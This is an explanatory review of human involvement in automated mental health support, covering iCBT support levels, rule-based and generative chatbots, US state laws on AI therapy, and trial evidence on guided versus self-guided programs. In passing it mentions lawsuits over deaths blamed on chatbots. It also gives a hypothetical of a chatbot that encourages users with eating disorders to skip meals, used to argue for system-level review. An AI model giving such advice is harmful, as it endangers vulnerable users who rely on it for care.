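# How much human involvement makes automated psychological support safe and effective

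## Automated psychological support and the ways people take part in it

In automated psychological support, software does much of a therapist's work in helping people with depression, anxiety and similar problems. It presents explanations, sets exercises and responds to what the user types or selects. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum programmed ELIZA, the first chatbot, to imitate a psychotherapist. Interest today comes largely from a shortage of care. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* that up to 85% of people receive no mental health care, especially in low- and middle-income countries.

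Most online programs still involve a person. That person may interview users before they start or write to them every week. In some services, the person only reads alerts and never meets users.

### What a user meets

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep low mood or anxiety going. Internet-delivered CBT, or iCBT, teaches this through structured online lessons and exercises. These programs date from the late 1990s. *Human contact in internet-based interventions for depression* (Krieger, Bur and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual program as mostly text, with some audio and video, spread over 6 to 12 weeks.

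*A randomized controlled trial of Internet-delivered guided and unguided cognitive behaviour therapy* (Watkins, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) used SilverCloud, a commercial program, with British university students. The program has eight core modules of one to two weeks each. Students start with a video about CBT and a tool for mapping how their thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. Later they schedule activities, notice and test gloomy thoughts or, in the anxiety version, approach a feared situation in small steps. In the last module they write a plan for staying well. The lessons are fixed, so a clinician can read all of them before the first student logs in.

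A rule-based chatbot offers similar material as a conversation. Its developers write the replies in advance, and the program picks among them by following a decision tree or matching words in the user's message. Woebot, the best-known example, worked this way with replies that therapists had approved, according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Most sessions took five to ten minutes. In *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a randomised trial that used Woebot, a typical session opened with a question about mood, moved to a guided CBT exercise and sometimes added a short video. When a user writes something the developers did not foresee, a rule-based chatbot may reply with a stock phrase of comfort that misses the user's point. Woebot's maker discontinued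 the app in 2025, as developers were moving to language models.

A generative chatbot composes each reply with a language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested a prototype from their employer, the American company Spring Health. It had no lessons to complete, and users talked with it for about an hour a week. The developers instructed the model to acknowledge feelings, clarify goals and suggest brief coping exercises, and to avoid diagnosis. Clinicians can approve a script once, before anyone uses it, but a generative chatbot's replies do not exist until the user writes, so some of the checking has to continue for as long as people use it.

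Many products mix the two methods. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe an assistant that uses ChatGPT for everyday conversation but switches to prewritten messages with crisis lines when it detects talk of suicide or self-harm. Labels don't reliably show which method a product uses. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, an overview of reviews, found that one review classed Woebot as "retrieval-based" and another as "AI-driven", so an older review of "AI chatbots" may well include programs that only chose among prewritten replies.

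### Seven levels of support

Researchers have long sorted programs into two groups. Guided treatment includes contact with a person during the program, and self-guided treatment does not. In practice, studies draw this line in different places. Krieger and colleagues define unguided use as having no contact at all. *The effectiveness of self-guided interventions in adults with depressive symptoms* (Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues, 2024) counted a program as self-guided even if a person telephoned every week, as long as the caller did not discuss the content of the therapy. In the "unguided" half of the SilverCloud trial, practitioners send reminders to students who have not logged in.

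A finer scale comes from a 2026 network meta-analysis of iCBT for depression, which grades each program by the most intensive help on offer:

- No support: the user gets a login and works through the lessons alone, without reminders from a person or from the program.
- Technical support: someone will reset her password or get a video to play, but will not encourage her or discuss the exercises.
- Automated support: the program itself sends encouragement or feedback. In *Self‐help cognitive behavioral therapy for gaze anxiety in young adults*, a trial protocol, users get an automatic email every Monday morning. Feedback that an algorithm tailors to the user belongs here too, so a chatbot with no staff behind it can fall at this level.
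- Support on demand: a person is available, but the user has to ask. A program might show a counsellor's number on every page and leave the call to her.
- Minimal coaching: a person encourages the user to keep going and does nothing more clinical than that. The trial in *Efficacy of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Subthreshold Depression Among Older Adults* is a good example because its program carried the name "clinician-guided", while the clinicians' role was to give technical help and encouragement.
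- Full coaching: a guide gives brief, partly standardised feedback on the user's work without going deeply into therapeutic strategy. The guided half of the SilverCloud trial probably belongs here. A practitioner reviews each finished module, using a written template or a call of 15 to 30 minutes, and points the student back to exercises worth repeating. An optional first call to tailor the treatment pulls it somewhat towards the next level.
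- Therapeutic support: a guide, usually a licensed therapist, gives structured clinical advice fitted to the individual. In *Effectiveness and prediction of treatment adherence to guided internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, a study of health anxiety in routine psychiatric care, a psychologist commented on each patient's homework, opened the next module and wrote at least once a week.

"Guide" here means anyone who supports the user through the program, whether a therapist, coach or trained layperson. The guide's qualifications do not determine the level of human involvement, as the clinicians in the older adults' trial show. The software does not determine it either. *Efficacy of an online self-help programme with automated or individualised psychological support* describes one program for people caring for someone with depression, which came either with automated support or with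 personal messages from psychologists three times a week.

Grading programs by their most intensive element gives odd results in borderline cases. The "unguided" half of the SilverCloud trial would arguably count as minimal coaching because practitioners follow up with absent students. Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues avoided this problem in *Dismantling, optimising and personalising internet cognitive-behavioural therapy for depression* by recording each ingredient separately. In their scheme, one program can combine automated encouragement, human encouragement and therapeutic guidance, and a discussion group among users counts as human encouragement. The seven levels are easier to compare but hide such mixtures.

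### Six jobs for a person

Support levels describe the help a user receives during treatment. They leave out what people do before treatment starts and most of the work they do out of the user's sight. It is more useful to ask which jobs a service gives to people and which it leaves to software. Six jobs matter for what follows.

Either software or a person must decide who enters a program. The SilverCloud trial screened applicants automatically with online questionnaires. Other trials use a diagnostic interview, by telephone or in person, to check whether the program suits the applicant. The interview also provides initial human contact, meaning contact with a person before treatment starts, and Krieger and colleagues cite evidence from face-to-face treatment that it makes patients feel taken seriously. An interview that a service adds for administrative reasons may therefore also have some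 therapeutic effect.

The same guide often both teaches and encourages users. Teaching deals with the content, such as why an exercise failed or which one to try next, while encouragement helps the user keep going. *Providing Human Support for the Use of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Werntz, Amado and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular model of encouragement called supportive accountability, in which a coach whom the user sees as trustworthy, kind and competent holds the user accountable for finishing the program. This coaching requires no clinical discussion and takes less time than therapy.

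Watching for danger means noticing signs that a user may harm herself or someone else, or that someone may harm her. Responding to danger means acting on those signs, such as by phoning her or calling an ambulance. Escalation is the step between them, when the software passes a user or a conversation to a person. Graupensperger and colleagues divided the work at escalation. An automatic classifier scanned every conversation, and clinicians read each flagged transcript within two hours to decide whether to call. Two hours is fast for an outpatient clinic, but a person in immediate danger may need help sooner.

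The remaining job is to check the software by reading what a chatbot told its users and judging whether it was accurate and safe. This is different from watching for danger, although the two are easily confused because both involve reading transcripts. A chatbot can give bad advice to a user who is in no danger, and a user can be in danger even when every reply is sound. Some services check for both. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe Clare, a chatbot with a separate filter that screens both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies and is deliberately set to flag more than necessary for human review. The commitment is less definite in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot that paired a chatbot with group CBT. Its therapists "had the capacity to monitor exchanges", which doesn't specify how many they read. A person who checks messages or alerts is a reviewer, and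 may have no contact with the user.

Suppose Ines, who has moderate depression, can choose between two services. One is an iCBT program with a coach who interviews her by phone, then calls every week to explain the exercises and encourage her, but does not see her questionnaires or worksheets. The other is a generative chatbot with a reviewer who will contact her only in an emergency.

| Job | iCBT program with a coach | Chatbot with a reviewer |
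|---|---|---|
| Choose who enters | Coach, by phone interview | Automatic questionnaire |
| Teach | Coach | Chatbot |
| Encourage | Coach | Automatic reminders |
| Watch for danger | Automatic check of questionnaire answers | Reviewer, reading flagged conversations |
| Respond to danger | Automatic screen with crisis numbers | Reviewer, by phone |
| Check the software | Nobody, once the lessons are written | Reviewer, reading a sample of replies |

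Both companies could truthfully advertise a "human in the loop", but the coach and the reviewer have no tasks in common. A trial of the coached program would not test whether the reviewer catches emergencies, and a trial of the chatbot would not test whether weekly calls would have kept Ines doing her exercises.

### How trials measure the result

Most trials rely on short questionnaires that users fill in themselves. On the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9), users rate how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 27. The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7) covers seven symptoms of anxiety in the same way, with a maximum of 21. A score of 10 is a common threshold on both, and a student who reaches it on either scale can qualify for the SilverCloud trial.

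The ninth question of the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so researchers also use it to exclude people from trials, though their rules differ. Graupensperger and colleagues excluded anyone who reported any such thoughts in the past two weeks, and then measured depression with the PHQ-8, which omits the question. Watkins and colleagues exclude only students who have the thoughts on more than half the days and also report an intention or a plan. Stricter rules make a trial less informative about how a service copes with suicidal users.

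Many people with depression improve anyway, so researchers need a control group to know whether a program helped. Some trials put the control group on a waiting list, and these people know they will get the treatment later. Others provide care as usual, which means whatever treatment people would ordinarily have and so varies widely. Furukawa and colleagues reserved the term for groups with access to conventional drug treatment and reclassified trials in which "usual" care was only watchful waiting or follow-up by community nurses. Other trials give the control group a neutral activity to match the attention that treated users receive. The choice matters because a program can look better against a waiting list than against active usual care without having helped anyone more.

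Trials use different scales, so reviewers convert results into a common unit. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores) and corrected for small samples:

g = (control average − treatment average) ÷ pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9))

Here N is the number of people in both groups together, and lower scores mean fewer symptoms, so a positive g favours the treatment. With 40 people, the correction shrinks the result by only 2%. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. To plan their trial, Watkins and colleagues took 2.59 points on the PHQ-9 as the smallest difference that matters clinically and assumed a standard deviation of 5.4, which makes a g of about 0.48. With that standard deviation, a g of 0.3 would be roughly 1.6 points. For the GAD-7 they used a difference of 4 points and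 a standard deviation of 5.07, which makes a g of about 0.79. Some studies without a control group also report a g for the change in one group from start to finish. That figure includes any recovery that would have happened anyway, so it isn't comparable with a g from a controlled trial.

Researchers usually compare events such as dropping out using the risk ratio, which is the proportion of people affected in one group divided by the proportion in the other. If 30 of 100 treated users and 20 of 100 controls drop out, the risk ratio is 1.5. A 95% confidence interval around g or a risk ratio gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes 0 for g, or 1 for a risk ratio, the data are still compatible with no difference between the groups.

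Study dropout means failing to complete the final assessment, whereas adherence is how much of the program a user completes. A user who abandons SilverCloud after one module but answers the last questionnaire is therefore not a study dropout. Finishing five of the eight modules counts as compliance for Watkins and colleagues, who ask for four, but as treatment dropout for Furukawa and colleagues, who generally required 80% of the content.

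Few trials compare one support level directly with another, so network meta-analysis combines those direct comparisons with indirect ones made through a shared control. If therapeutic support beat a waiting list by 0.6 in some trials and technical support beat it by 0.4 in others, the indirect estimate would be that therapeutic support is better by 0.2. This estimate is valid only if the two sets of trials are similar in everything else that affects the outcome, such as how ill the participants were and whether anyone interviewed them first.

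## Four views on how much a person must do

Clinicians, researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about which of these jobs need a person. Some want a qualified clinician to direct each user's care, and several American states now require this. Others think a coach can provide most of the benefit of human involvement in a few minutes a week. Many developers would have people handle admission and emergencies but leave treatment to software. A newer view, which generative chatbots have made more pressing, is that people should supervise the software as a whole and don't need to meet its users.

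### A clinician should direct each person's care

Supporters of this view start from what a clinician notices and decides during treatment. An opinion piece in the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, describes how clinicians draw on facial expressions, meaningful pauses and contact with the client's family when making decisions. Typed messages give a chatbot very little of this information. Testimony for the same Maine bill, on file with the Maine Legislature, puts more weight on professional training, judgement and ethics. It also favours enforcing the rule through the boards that already license therapists. A therapist who ignores an obvious danger can lose their licence, a penalty that cannot apply to an unlicensed chatbot.

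The sponsors of a similar law in Colorado cited both quality and safety. Senator Kyle Mullica said in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law* that no "AI-generated algorithm can replace the expertise, nuance, and connection" of human professionals. Senator Judy Amabile, in a statement from the Colorado House Democrats, pointed to lawsuits over deaths that plaintiffs blame on chatbots. The American Psychological Association likewise told the public, in a November 2025 health advisory, not to use generative chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional.

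Illinois wrote a strict form of this view into law a month after Nevada's restrictions on AI therapy took effect. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, nobody may offer therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and similar support, but may not let it:

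- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- produce treatment plans or recommendations without the professional's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The act defines therapeutic communication broadly enough to include offering reassurance or empathy to a client in distress, which is much of what a generative chatbot does. Self-help materials are exempt if they are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy, so a set of fixed CBT lessons can qualify. MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025) reports that the state's press release gave protecting the jobs of qualified providers as a reason for the act, in addition to protecting patients.

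Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states would stop a therapist from using an automatic classifier to flag suicidal messages. The act may also apply to some human coaches. It counts any service provided to treat or improve a person's mental health as therapy, except religious counselling and peer support from people with lived experience. A company that sells iCBT guided by unlicensed coaches as a treatment for depression would arguably break the law even if it used no AI.

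Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also passed laws in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). These laws require quite different things of the clinician, though news reports tend to call them all bans. Suppose a therapist treating Ines for depression wants her to talk to a generative chatbot between sessions as part of the treatment, and will read the transcripts the next morning.

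This is illegal in Illinois, however carefully the therapist reads. Maine's law seems to impose much the same ban, based on a summary by the law firm Orrick, but it exempts approved research and interventions authorised by federal health authorities. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) allows a chatbot to communicate therapeutically with a client only while the therapist takes part in real time, and it expressly rules out reviewing the conversation afterwards as a substitute.

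Vermont might allow the arrangement. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) permits AI tools that comply with health privacy law if a mental health professional "reviews and approves any mental health services". It does not specify whether approval must come before the chatbot replies. Its definition of a professional is much wider than Illinois's and includes peer support providers and some unlicensed psychotherapists.

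Rhode Island is the most permissive of these states. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) lets a chatbot communicate with a client who has consented and already has a treatment relationship with the provider. The provider must keep "reasonable therapeutic oversight" of the client's use but is not responsible for the system's design or outputs. In Illinois, a professional who uses AI for support tasks is fully responsible for the AI's output. Under the Rhode Island act, Ines would have a clinician helping her, but the act would not require that clinician to check the software.

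The Colorado law treats therapists more strictly than companies. The act does not stop a company without clinicians from offering a chatbot to the public, provided the company does not present it as therapy, as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, or as confidential in the way therapy is. A therapist may recommend self-help and coaching tools that do not diagnose or treat a disorder and that clearly state that they do not replace clinical care.

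States also differ over products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, has cleared. Rhode Island exempts them, and Vermont accepts them when a mental health professional prescribes or recommends them. Colorado exempts only those that do not treat mental health disorders, so a program cleared to treat depression would seem to fall outside the exemption. Illinois has no exemption for cleared products or for research.

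Another group of laws restricts what companies may claim about their products. Moen (2026) reports in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* that Tennessee's law is a single sentence against advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. Missouri passed a similar rule as part of a large health care bill, according to Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026). *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, explains that Nebraska requires conversational AI to disclose that it is not human and bars its makers from presenting it as designed to provide professional mental health care. Nevada's 2025 law restricts claims and also bars companies from offering AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, according to Moen.

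*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) counted Tennessee among the bans, although its law covers only claims. California nearly joined the list, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its bill (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*, 2026).

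### A little structured contact gives most of the benefit

People who favour brief coaching agree that human contact matters but doubt that it has to be therapy. In face-to-face treatment, the therapist both delivers the content and keeps the patient coming back. In an online program, the lessons deliver the content, so a coach can concentrate on getting the user to do them, which takes less time and perhaps less training.

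Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011), in *Supportive Accountability*, give the best-known explanation of why a coach helps people stick with a program. They found little in clinical research to explain it, so they drew on organisational psychology, research on motivation and studies of how people communicate through computers. Their central idea is accountability, the expectation that someone may ask you to justify what you did or didn't do. They argue that this requires another person, though contact by email is enough. In the studies they cite, automated reminders also improve adherence, but by less than human contact does.

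The user must first accept the coach as someone entitled to ask, which Mohr and colleagues call legitimacy. A coach earns it by seeming honest, caring and competent, and by giving something in return, such as time and help with problems. The user does not strictly need to like the coach, which is one way legitimacy differs from the bond between patient and therapist, but Mohr and colleagues expect a bond to strengthen the effect. Legitimacy can begin before the first contact, since a professional-looking website from a known university gives its coaches some credibility. Later it depends partly on small things, such as whether the coach calls at the agreed time.

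Next, the coach and user agree on what the user will do. The expectations should be clear and concern actions within the user's control. Ines can promise to plan two walks and complete a worksheet, but not that her depression score will fall by Friday. Research on accountability fairly consistently finds that holding people responsible for outcomes lowers adherence and raises distress. Goals about actions can also backfire. If Ines agrees only to log in three times a week, she may click through the pages and learn nothing, so the coach should connect the task to something she cares about, such as seeing friends again.

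Ines is more likely to think honestly about what got in the way if she agreed to the expectation a week before the coach asks about it. If she first learns of it when the coach asks, she is likely to defend herself and spend the call looking for excuses.

The last step is for someone to check on the person's progress. Ines's coach does not see her worksheets, but Ines knows that the coach will ask about them on the next call. Expecting that question can affect what she does on Tuesday evening, so a short call might influence her whole week. Monitoring can also feel like surveillance and demoralise people, so Mohr and colleagues advise coaches to explain in advance why they will check and to make clear that there is no penalty for an unfinished task. Even in this light form of support, they want coaches to watch for worsening symptoms and suicide risk.

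The model does not imply that more contact is always better. Some users are motivated enough on their own to need no coach, and others will not use a program however much support they get. Most people probably fall between these extremes, and the authors recommend fitting the amount of support to the person. They also expect support to become less useful once a user has settled into the program. A coach who keeps checking on someone who is doing well may seem controlling or seem to doubt the user's ability, which could reduce adherence. A service built on the model would call Ines often in the first weeks and less often once she was completing her exercises.

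The medium affects the contact too. Email lacks the tone of voice of a phone call, but people adapt surprisingly well to text. They often disclose more in writing than face to face, and early on they tend to imagine an unseen partner favorably. Mohr and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing each other's photographs made long-term email partners feel less warmly about each other. A negative or careless message can also do more damage in text, because the reader has few other cues. Mohr and colleagues suggest combining media. For example, a user might raise something embarrassing by email, receive a sympathetic reply and then discuss it by phone.

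Mohr and colleagues called the model their "best guess" and noted that nobody had yet tested its components in clinical interventions. It is a theory of adherence, so the claim that brief coaching gives most of the benefit also depends on whether using a program more makes people better. Mohr and colleagues thought suitable lay coaches might do as well as professionals. They were writing in 2011, when an automated message meant a standard reminder, so they did not consider whether software that converses fluently could make a user feel accountable.

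### Software can treat many people alone

The argument for self-guided treatment is that it can reach people who would otherwise get no treatment. A modest benefit for each user could add up to a large one across a population. Nicholas Jacobson, whose group at Dartmouth College developed the generative chatbot Therabot, said in 2025 that the United States had about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Closing that gap by training more therapists would take decades.

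Even brief coaching is limited by coaches' time. A coach who spends 15 minutes a week on each user and has 30 hours a week for contact can support 120 people, so a million users would need more than 8,000 coaches. Software can support more users without more appointments, and it is available at night when clinics are closed. It may also reach people who would never agree to speak to a therapist.

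Under this view, someone may still interview applicants and send those who need more intensive care elsewhere, and someone must respond when a user is in danger. Otherwise, the user works alone. Supporters can cite Mohr and colleagues, who accept that some people do well without a coach. A service would then need to either identify these people at entry or let everyone start alone and offer a guide to those who struggle.

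Company founders also cite public demand. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the chatbot company Earkick, told Newsday that millions of people already use these tools and will not give them up. By this argument, a ban on therapy chatbots would push people towards general-purpose chatbots that were not designed for therapy. The Illinois law would also block any product offered as therapy without a licensed professional, even one with excellent trial results.

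Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, already require something close to this minimum. Moen counted twelve such laws in eleven states by October 2026. They require notice that the user is talking to an AI and a procedure for referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They don't require a clinician to be involved in ordinary conversations. Gluck and Fryc, who track chatbot legislation for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, distinguish these laws from bills on mental health chatbots, which often require licensed oversight. The same person may well use both kinds of chatbot for the same problem.

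People can argue that chatbots widen access to care and still want them supervised. Michael Heinz, Jacobson's colleague on Therabot, said in 2025 that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, because of the range of high-risk situations it might face. His caution suggests a different way of using scarce clinicians.

### People should supervise the system

Coaches know only the users they speak to. Suppose a chatbot encourages people with eating disorders to skip meals, but only when they mention an upcoming sports event. Each coach might see this once and take it for an isolated mistake, while a reviewer who reads thousands of conversations could see the pattern. The developer could then correct it for every user. On this view, a company may protect more people by spending its time on checking the software instead of on weekly calls.

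Before release, testers can pose as users in rare and dangerous situations to see how the chatbot responds. After release, reviewers can read a sample of transcripts to estimate how often it gives poor advice. Automatic alerts direct them to conversations that may need immediate attention. Through incident reports, the company learns of harms it missed, such as a hospital admission reported by a relative.

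The best-known plan for handing work to AI gradually comes from the psychologist Elizabeth Stade and her colleagues, in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (2024). They compare the process to the development of self-driving cars and describe three stages:

- Assistive AI does limited tasks for a clinician, such as collecting information before a first appointment or drafting notes.
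- Collaborative AI takes more of a lead, for example by suggesting a treatment plan or a reply to a patient, and the clinician edits or approves it.
- Fully autonomous AI assesses the patient, chooses the treatment and delivers it without a clinician's direct oversight.

Stade and colleagues want developers to move through these stages cautiously and evaluate safety as they go, especially suicide risk. They leave open whether full autonomy will prove safe or desirable. A single service can be at different stages for different tasks. Under the Illinois act, AI may draft a treatment plan for a therapist to approve, which is collaborative work, but may not hold a therapeutic conversation with the client, even under supervision.

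The stages describe how much AI does for a patient, not how closely people watch the system. Ines's chatbot is autonomous in conversation because its replies reach her before any reviewer sees them, no matter how many reviewers the company employs. Supporters of system supervision therefore need a standard for the supervision itself, and the FDA has begun to consider what that standard should include.

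The FDA generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat a disorder, while a product sold for general wellness can avoid that status. On 6 November 2025, the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had authorised at that point. The FDA asked the panel to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, then gradually changed the case. In one version, people could buy the chatbot without a prescription. In others, it diagnosed depression itself, treated several conditions or served children.

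These changes remove human involvement at different points. A prescription requires a clinician to approve the treatment at the start, even if nobody follows the user afterwards. Selling the product directly removes that clinician, and with autonomous diagnosis the software makes the diagnosis itself. For each case, the agency wanted advice on the risks, the evidence to require before sale and the monitoring needed afterwards.

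In December 2025, the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot covering digital devices for several groups of conditions, including behavioural health. The agency may choose not to enforce some requirements, such as authorisation before sale, for selected manufacturers. In return, the manufacturers collect and report data on how their devices perform in use. The pilot is not specific to generative chatbots, but it shows how a regulator can supervise a product through its results without requiring a clinician in every conversation.

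Among the states, Utah comes closest to this approach. Its 2025 law permits mental health chatbots. Companies must tell users they are talking to an AI and may not sell what users type, according to Moen. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defence if the authorities later accuse it of a violation. Utah's law therefore rewards companies for planning how to run their systems safely, while the Illinois law depends on who conducted the therapy. A chatbot can meet Utah's rules and still be illegal in Illinois, as Quartz (2026) points out.

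### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is about whether human support adds any benefit. Supporters of clinicians and of coaches expect guided users to improve more than people who use the same program alone. Supporters of self-guided treatment expect the difference to be small, or to matter only for some users. If there is a difference, the next dispute is about how much support is needed. Supporters of clinicians expect skilled, individual advice to work better than simple encouragement. Under Mohr and colleagues' model, a modest amount of contact should produce most of the benefit, and extra contact may eventually be useless or counterproductive.

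Whether a chatbot could replace a coach depends on why the coach helps. If users benefit from knowing that a human being will ask about their week, a chatbot that sends the same words would not have the same effect. If the words themselves help, a good enough chatbot could take over much of the job. The accountability model's clearest prediction is that coaching reduces dropout, since a user who expects a call has a reason to continue. But self-guided programs can lose many users and still help more people in total if they reach far more of them, so supporters of coached and self-guided programs may draw different conclusions from the same dropout figures.

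Those who want a clinician in charge expect a person who knows the user to notice when treatment is making her worse. Those who would supervise the system think the larger danger is faults that repeat across many users. They also disagree about how to detect harm. A weekly call may reveal distress that Ines would never type, but an automatic alert can pick up a message she sends six days before the next call. How well either works depends on what users disclose and how quickly someone responds.

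Proponents of every view also have to consider how to use clinicians' limited time. A clinician can use an hour for one person's therapy, short calls with several users, or reading transcripts from a much larger group. People may agree about how much each activity helps but still choose differently because they disagree about whether to give more help to a few people or less help to many.

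## Whether human guidance reduces symptoms more than software alone

By the end of treatment, guided programs have on average reduced depression and anxiety slightly more than self-guided ones, but a year later the difference has usually disappeared. Much of the evidence comes from trials that compared one kind of program with a control group. Trials that randomised people between guided and self-guided versions of the same program are a better test, but there are fewer of them, and many found no significant difference.

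### Seven levels of support against usual care

The 2026 network meta-analysis that supplied the seven support levels pooled 141 randomised trials with 32,197 participants, including 14,837 in control groups. All participants were adults with a diagnosis of depression or a score above the cut-off on a depression scale. The programs had to work without live sessions, so the analysis excluded trials that combined iCBT with face-to-face therapy or delivered it by video call. Full coaching was the most common level, with 48 treatment groups. Therapeutic support and no support had 37 each, minimal coaching 22, technical support 15, automated support 12 and support on demand 7.

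Every level beat a waiting list, by a g of between 0.54 and 0.81. Care as usual is a harder test, and there the effects were roughly half as large:

| Support level | g against care as usual (95% interval) | Responders per 100, if 20 respond under care as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic support | 0.42 (0.30 to 0.55) | 34 |
| Full coaching | 0.31 (0.20 to 0.43) | 30 |
| Automated support | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 29 |
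| Technical support | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.33) | 24 |

The last column converts g into people. A responder here is anyone who improves past some fixed line, and the conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups:

treated response rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(control response rate) + g)

Φ converts a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the average, into the share of people below that position. Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. If 20% of controls respond, Φ⁻¹(0.20) is −0.84, so the average control falls 0.84 standard deviations short of the threshold for response. Therapeutic support moves the average person 0.42 closer, to −0.42, and Φ(−0.42) is 0.34. Automated support moves the average person 0.30 closer, to −0.54, and Φ(−0.54) is 0.29. Out of 100 users, a therapist's support would produce about 14 more responders than usual care and automated support about nine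 more, a difference of four or five people.

The difference between therapeutic and automated support may not be real, because it is not statistically significant (its 95% interval includes zero). Nor is the difference between therapeutic support and full coaching. The seven levels make 21 possible pairs, and only two of them differed significantly. Therapeutic support outperformed minimal coaching by 0.19 (0.03 to 0.35) and technical support by 0.27 (0.08 to 0.45). Chance alone would produce about one significant difference among 21 comparisons. Technical support was the only level that did not significantly outperform care as usual.

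The order of the support levels is odd if human help drives the results. The advantage of 0.19 over minimal coaching puts minimal coaching at about 0.23 against care as usual. That is below automated support, although a coach who encourages users should do at least as well as an automatic email. Technical support ranked last, behind programs with no support at all. A helpdesk is unlikely to make the lessons less effective, so the trials that offered technical support probably differed from the others in some other way.

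Other results from the network support this. When the researchers kept only the 45 trials with a low risk of bias, no level of support differed significantly from another. Automated support ranked first, with a g of 0.66 (0.40 to 0.92), more than twice its estimate in the full analysis. Better trials deserve more weight, but the whole network contains only 12 groups with automated support, so this estimate must come from very few of them. When the researchers instead added back an outlying study, programs with no support moved into second place at 0.33, while therapeutic support stayed at 0.41.

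The network also failed a global test of consistency, which checks whether direct and indirect comparisons of treatments agree. For example, trials that compare therapeutic with automated support directly should find about the same difference as an indirect comparison through control groups. The test statistic was 110, whereas a consistent network would give about 32. A second method, which checks one pair of treatments at a time, did not identify any particular pair as inconsistent. True effects also varied between trials by a standard deviation of about 0.22, nearly double the difference between therapeutic and automated support. The network is good evidence that most forms of iCBT help people with depression, but much weaker evidence about which level of support is best.

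### Severity and the value of a guide

Guidance could help some users a great deal and others not at all, and an average would not show this. To look for such differences, Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, obtained individual patient records from 39 of the 42 eligible trials. They could use data from 8,107 people in 36 trials, and they put nearly all the results on the PHQ-9 scale. Individual records let researchers examine how the benefit changes with each person's starting score, whereas published results usually give only group averages.

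Guided users finished treatment 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than self-guided users (0.2 to 1.4). This difference is less than a third of the 2.59 points that Watkins and colleagues regarded as clinically important, and it equals a g of about 0.15 with the standard deviation of 5.4 that they assumed. Self-guided iCBT was 0.9 points better than usual treatment, so adding a guide roughly doubled a small benefit.

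The starting score mattered more than any other characteristic the researchers examined. They used their model to estimate what a guide would add for four invented patients. A single, unemployed woman of 35 with a very severe score of 25 would finish 2.2 points lower with a guide. For a 41-year-old woman with a score of 14, similar to Ines, the gain would be 0.9 points. For an employed man of 55 in a relationship, with a score of 10, it would be 0.2 points. For a man with a score of 8, the estimate slightly favoured having no guide. The intervals for both men included zero, but they were wide enough that a worthwhile benefit remained possible.

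Severely depressed people start with higher scores, which can drop by more points, and this could explain some of the pattern. If a guide removed an extra tenth of everyone's symptoms, people with high scores would gain the most points. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers counted responders, meaning people whose scores at least halved. Among those who started with moderate depression, 46% responded with guidance and 39% without. Among those who started with moderately severe depression, 55% responded with guidance and 40% without.

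Overall, 48% of guided users and 37% of self-guided users responded, which looks like a larger effect than 0.8 points. Under the conversion formula, a g of 0.15 would raise a response rate of 37% to only about 43%. Guided and self-guided users mostly came from different trials, so the raw percentages may reflect differences between those trials as well as the effect of the guide.

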